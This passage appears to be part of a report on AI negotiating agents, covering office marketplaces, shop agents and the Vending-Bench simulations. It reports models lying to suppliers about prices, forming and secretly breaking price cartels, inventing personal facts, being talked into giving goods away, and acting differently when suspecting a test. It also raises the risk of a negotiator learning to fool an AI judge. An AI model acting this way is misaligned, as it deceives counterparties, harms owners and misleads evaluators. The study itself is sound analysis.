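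Oh and colleagues report that buyers do better in markets that allow deception, where deal rates are more than 10 percentage points higher. Their table shows that the rise comes from the settings with several products. In single-product sales, the average deal rate for their five original models was 78.4% without deception and 78.6% with it, and the average MERIT score rose by only 0.07. Buyers and sellers were both allowed to deceive, so any advantage from lying may have cancelled out.

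*EvoEmo* suggests that mild deception appears during optimisation because it is easier to discover than a good honest strategy, and that the reward would need a penalty to offset this. Training software already has access to each side's limit, so it could penalise false statements about that limit, just as the April reward penalised bids over budget. But a program can check a bid with simple arithmetic, while recognising a lie in free text would probably require another language model as judge. The trained negotiator could then learn to mislead the judge as well as the buyer.

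## Markets with real goods and long-running business tests

In most bargaining experiments, a researcher assigns the model a limit and no real goods change hands. An agent that shops for a real person has to find out what that person wants, often from a few sentences, and the person keeps what it buys. An agent that runs a business has to pursue the same aim through hundreds of dealings with suppliers, customers and rivals. In either case, the agent can bargain well and still fail the person it works for by pursuing the wrong goal.

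### An office marketplace

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents running on its Claude models trade its employees' belongings for a week (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic paid this out as a gift card, adding the value of what the volunteer had sold and subtracting the cost of what they had bought.

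The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language. Their owners couldn't step in or approve purchases, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The owners then met to exchange the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

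Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, with equal probability. Because the assignment was random and both models worked from the same interviews, the comparison measures how well each model pursued a goal that someone had described.

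| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The effect on an item's chance of selling is the least certain because it has the highest p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The price effects are large relative to the items' prices, which had a median of $12 and an average of $20.05. If both price effects apply at once, an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus, a quarter of the average price.

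The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $35 with Haiku. Opus had asked $60 for the ruby and let several interested agents bid the price up, while Haiku had asked $40 and come down. The asking prices already differed by $20, two thirds of the $30 difference in sale price.

Anthropic also reports that items averaged $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of having a weaker buyer, so the two groups of deals probably involved different goods. The estimates in the table are more reliable because they compare sales of the same item, but they don't fully isolate the effect of haggling because, as Anthropic points out, Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising trading partners.

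Even the Opus agents gave away information that a careful negotiator would keep private. One agent looking to buy a bicycle advertised a budget of up to $100. Another offered $3 for the ping-pong balls and said in the same message that its owner had allowed it to spend up to $5. The bicycle seller asked for only $75, and the two agents settled on $65, halfway between that price and the buyer's bid of $55. The disclosure seems to have done no harm among colleagues' agents, but a counterparty like the one in Liu's tests, which exploited any stated limit, would have asked for the full $100.

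### Whether the owners noticed

After the trading, Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four runs, without telling them which run was real or which model they'd had in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage.

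The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The result is consistent with nobody being able to tell the difference, but also with a fair number of people being able to. Satisfaction with individual deals also showed no clear difference. Opus users rated their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

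Participants also rated each deal's fairness from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. The average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. But if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, these averages could hide a disadvantage for Haiku, because ratings of deals where it overpaid would offset ratings of deals where it sold too cheaply.

The money at stake was also small. The 186 deals in the real market averaged between five and six per person, counting both purchases and sales. At a loss of about $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost its owner around $14. A loss that size is hard to notice when the runs also differ in which items changed hands. It would be even harder to notice outside an experiment, because a customer sees one result and never learns what a better agent would have achieved. This supports Anthropic's worry about unnoticed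 inequality more strongly than the survey does.

### Instructions from ordinary owners

Some participants asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others asked for aggressive bargaining, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." These requests made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining had no statistically significant advantage in the likelihood of selling an item. They got about $6 more for what they sold, but the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews accounted for almost all of that gap. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

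This comparison is weaker than the one between models, because participants chose their own instructions. Those who asked for hard bargaining may have differed in other ways, such as in the goods they owned. The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout a negotiation over a bicycle.

In Project Swap, the September 2026 book market, the model also mattered more than the instructions. Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Other studies have found larger effects from prompts. Anthropic cites work by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed, and in TERMS-Bench an automatic rewrite of GPT-5's advice clearly improved its results. The most likely explanation is that a person who asks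 for hard bargaining doesn't give the agent a strategy for when to concede or leave, whereas the rewritten advice came from an optimiser that could test it against results.

### What the agent knows about its owner

Project Swap was also meant to measure how well an agent understands the person it represents. Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy. Participants separately ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each ranking with their agent's. For any two books, agent and owner agreed on which was better 61% of the time.

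Anthropic calls this accuracy surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the typical agent ordered about 27 of them correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from tossing a coin. If an agent swaps one book for another that it ranks higher, and the pair is typical, the owner ends up with the book they like less 39% of the time, however skilfully the agent haggled. The loss to the owner is probably smaller than that figure suggests, since an agent is more likely to confuse two books that its owner likes almost equally.

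According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. The same problem appeared in Project Deal, where one agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. Anthropic was struck by how accurately the agent had guessed his taste, but the agent evidently did not know that he owned the board.

Haiku sold the bicycle for $38, a poor price, although it knew the owner wanted a good one. A stronger model helps with that kind of failure, but it would only have bought the duplicate snowboard on better terms. The snowboard's owner needed an interview that asked what he already owned, or a chance to approve the purchase. Laboratory tests largely miss failures like the snowboard purchase because they give the model its goal as a number or a table of payoffs.

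Agents can also invent facts when they lack information. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for replying slowly and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person online. This invention was harmless, but if an agent made up a fact about a used car's condition, the car's owner could be held responsible.

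### Purchasing by companies

Companies that use negotiating agents have much more money at stake than Anthropic's volunteers, but outsiders can learn less from the companies' deployments. Walmart's use of Pactum's agents with thousands of suppliers shows that automated negotiation happens on a large scale. Outsiders would need both sides' reservation prices to judge how well the agents bargain.

A company can most easily publish the share of suppliers that agreed and the saving compared with earlier prices. Suppose a retailer has been paying $100 for a case of cleaning supplies and would pay up to $110. Its agent gets the price down to $97, a saving of 3%. If the supplier would have accepted $80, there was $30 of surplus and the retailer captured 43% of it. If the supplier needed $96, there was only $14 and the retailer captured 93%. The saving is the same in both cases, but the agent could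 have lowered the price by another $17 in the first and only $1 in the second.

The deal rate is also hard to interpret because some of the refusals may be no-deal cases. Contracts cover more than price, so an apparent saving may have come with worse delivery or payment terms for the retailer.

Neither side has much reason to release the missing numbers. A supplier that learned of the $110 limit could ask for $110 at the next renewal, and the retailer could use the supplier's minimum in the same way. The retailer often doesn't know that minimum, but it could still test whether its agent negotiates better than its human buyers. It could randomly assign similar contracts to the agent or the buyers and compare the terms, much as Anthropic did with Opus and Haiku. This would show which negotiator does better, but not how much more either could have gotten.

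### Shops with real customers

Early agents had trouble pursuing a shop's goal, even though it is easier to state than a reader's taste in books. In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in its office. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, but Claudius did not take the offer, which would have made it about $85 before shipping. Employees also immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave. It refused their orders for sensitive items and their attempts to obtain harmful instructions, but being able to refuse such requests evidently did not make it good at recognising a profit.

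Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* did more damage, talking an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Neither shop is a controlled experiment, and customers who set out to fool a shopkeeper for fun are unusual. But a price of zero is below any seller's limit, and people persuaded the agent to accept it. The program in TERMS-Bench tried no tricks, so the near-absence of losing deals there is little evidence that agents would resist such customers.

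### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, tests whether a model can keep pursuing a goal for much longer. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year. It searches for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after agreeing to them, and reliable ones can go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, compared with ten rounds in the Yale tournament. This time the instructions fully state the owner's goal, specifying that only the final bank balance counts.

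In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished the test year with an average of $11,182, a record at the time. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, this is the score for running a vending machine alone, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents it as the result of a competition. GPT-6 Astra has since averaged $15,515. The best models kept pursuing their goal. Andon Labs says they stay equally active all year and find good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by switching to better suppliers.

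TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 got its result partly by inventing rival suppliers' bids. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) shows in detail how its successor, Opus 5.5, did the same. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

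In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. After the supplier refused its request for $1.00, it told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00. The competitor matched that price, saving it 26%. In another run, it reduced the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and presented the results as what a former distributor had charged. It also claimed that its three weeks of business with that distributor had lasted months.

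### Truces between rivals

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. In one July game, it played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The models knew that their rivals were also models, but not which model each rival was. They could email management to report problems, but management always replied that it might or might not act, and it never did.

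*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how one truce in that game collapsed. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, on the grounds that the move was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus matched that price, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty.

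A seller who has agreed to keep the price up can earn more by undercutting the others, at least until they respond. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles and choose the cheapest machine. If three sellers all charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and earns $19.50. If one of them charges a cent less, that seller sells all 90 at a profit of 64 cents and earns $57.60. A promise to keep the price up is therefore unreliable among sellers who care only about their own balance, unless they expect cheating to reduce their later profits.

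Opus soon broke more agreements than its rivals broke with it. According to a TechCrunch count repeated by TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus abandoned one truce with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while Kimi K3 lost out to both rivals' lower prices. Opus also became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

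All of this behaviour was consistent with Opus 5's goal. It had instructions to maximise its balance, and it broke its word to rivals and suppliers to do so. The owner of a real vending machine would also want to keep suppliers' trust and stay out of court, since price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States. The instructions included neither aim, and they were a complete statement of the owner's goal only because the owner was imaginary.

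### Whether dishonesty paid

A single lie can clearly make money, as it did with the $1.00 soda, but it is less clear that lying explains which models earn the most. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, came second with $14,428. Among the Claude models, the evidence leans towards a link between lying and higher earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels and none of the kinds of deception seen in earlier versions, but also lower earnings.

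Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. In the solo test, it averaged $9,235, which is $1,947 less than Opus 5. Refusing to collude can't explain the gap, because the solo test has no rivals to collude with. The two models may be equally good, since the leaderboard lists Opus 5's average with a margin of $2,094. To measure how honesty affects earnings, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without an instruction to tell the truth.

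The behaviour also does not necessarily carry over to real business. Days before the July results came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. According to TechFeed's summary of his argument, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs disputes that lying is harmless if a model knows it is in a simulation. People can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably.

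Suspicion can also distort a test in the opposite direction. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 spent the simulated year wondering whether it was being tested and recalled details of the benchmark's published paper, including how the simulation sets demand. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed, haggled weakly, and placed only orders too small for wholesale prices. It finished twelfth. A low score like this may reflect caution about a suspected test more than an inability to bargain, and the final balance alone can't separate the two.
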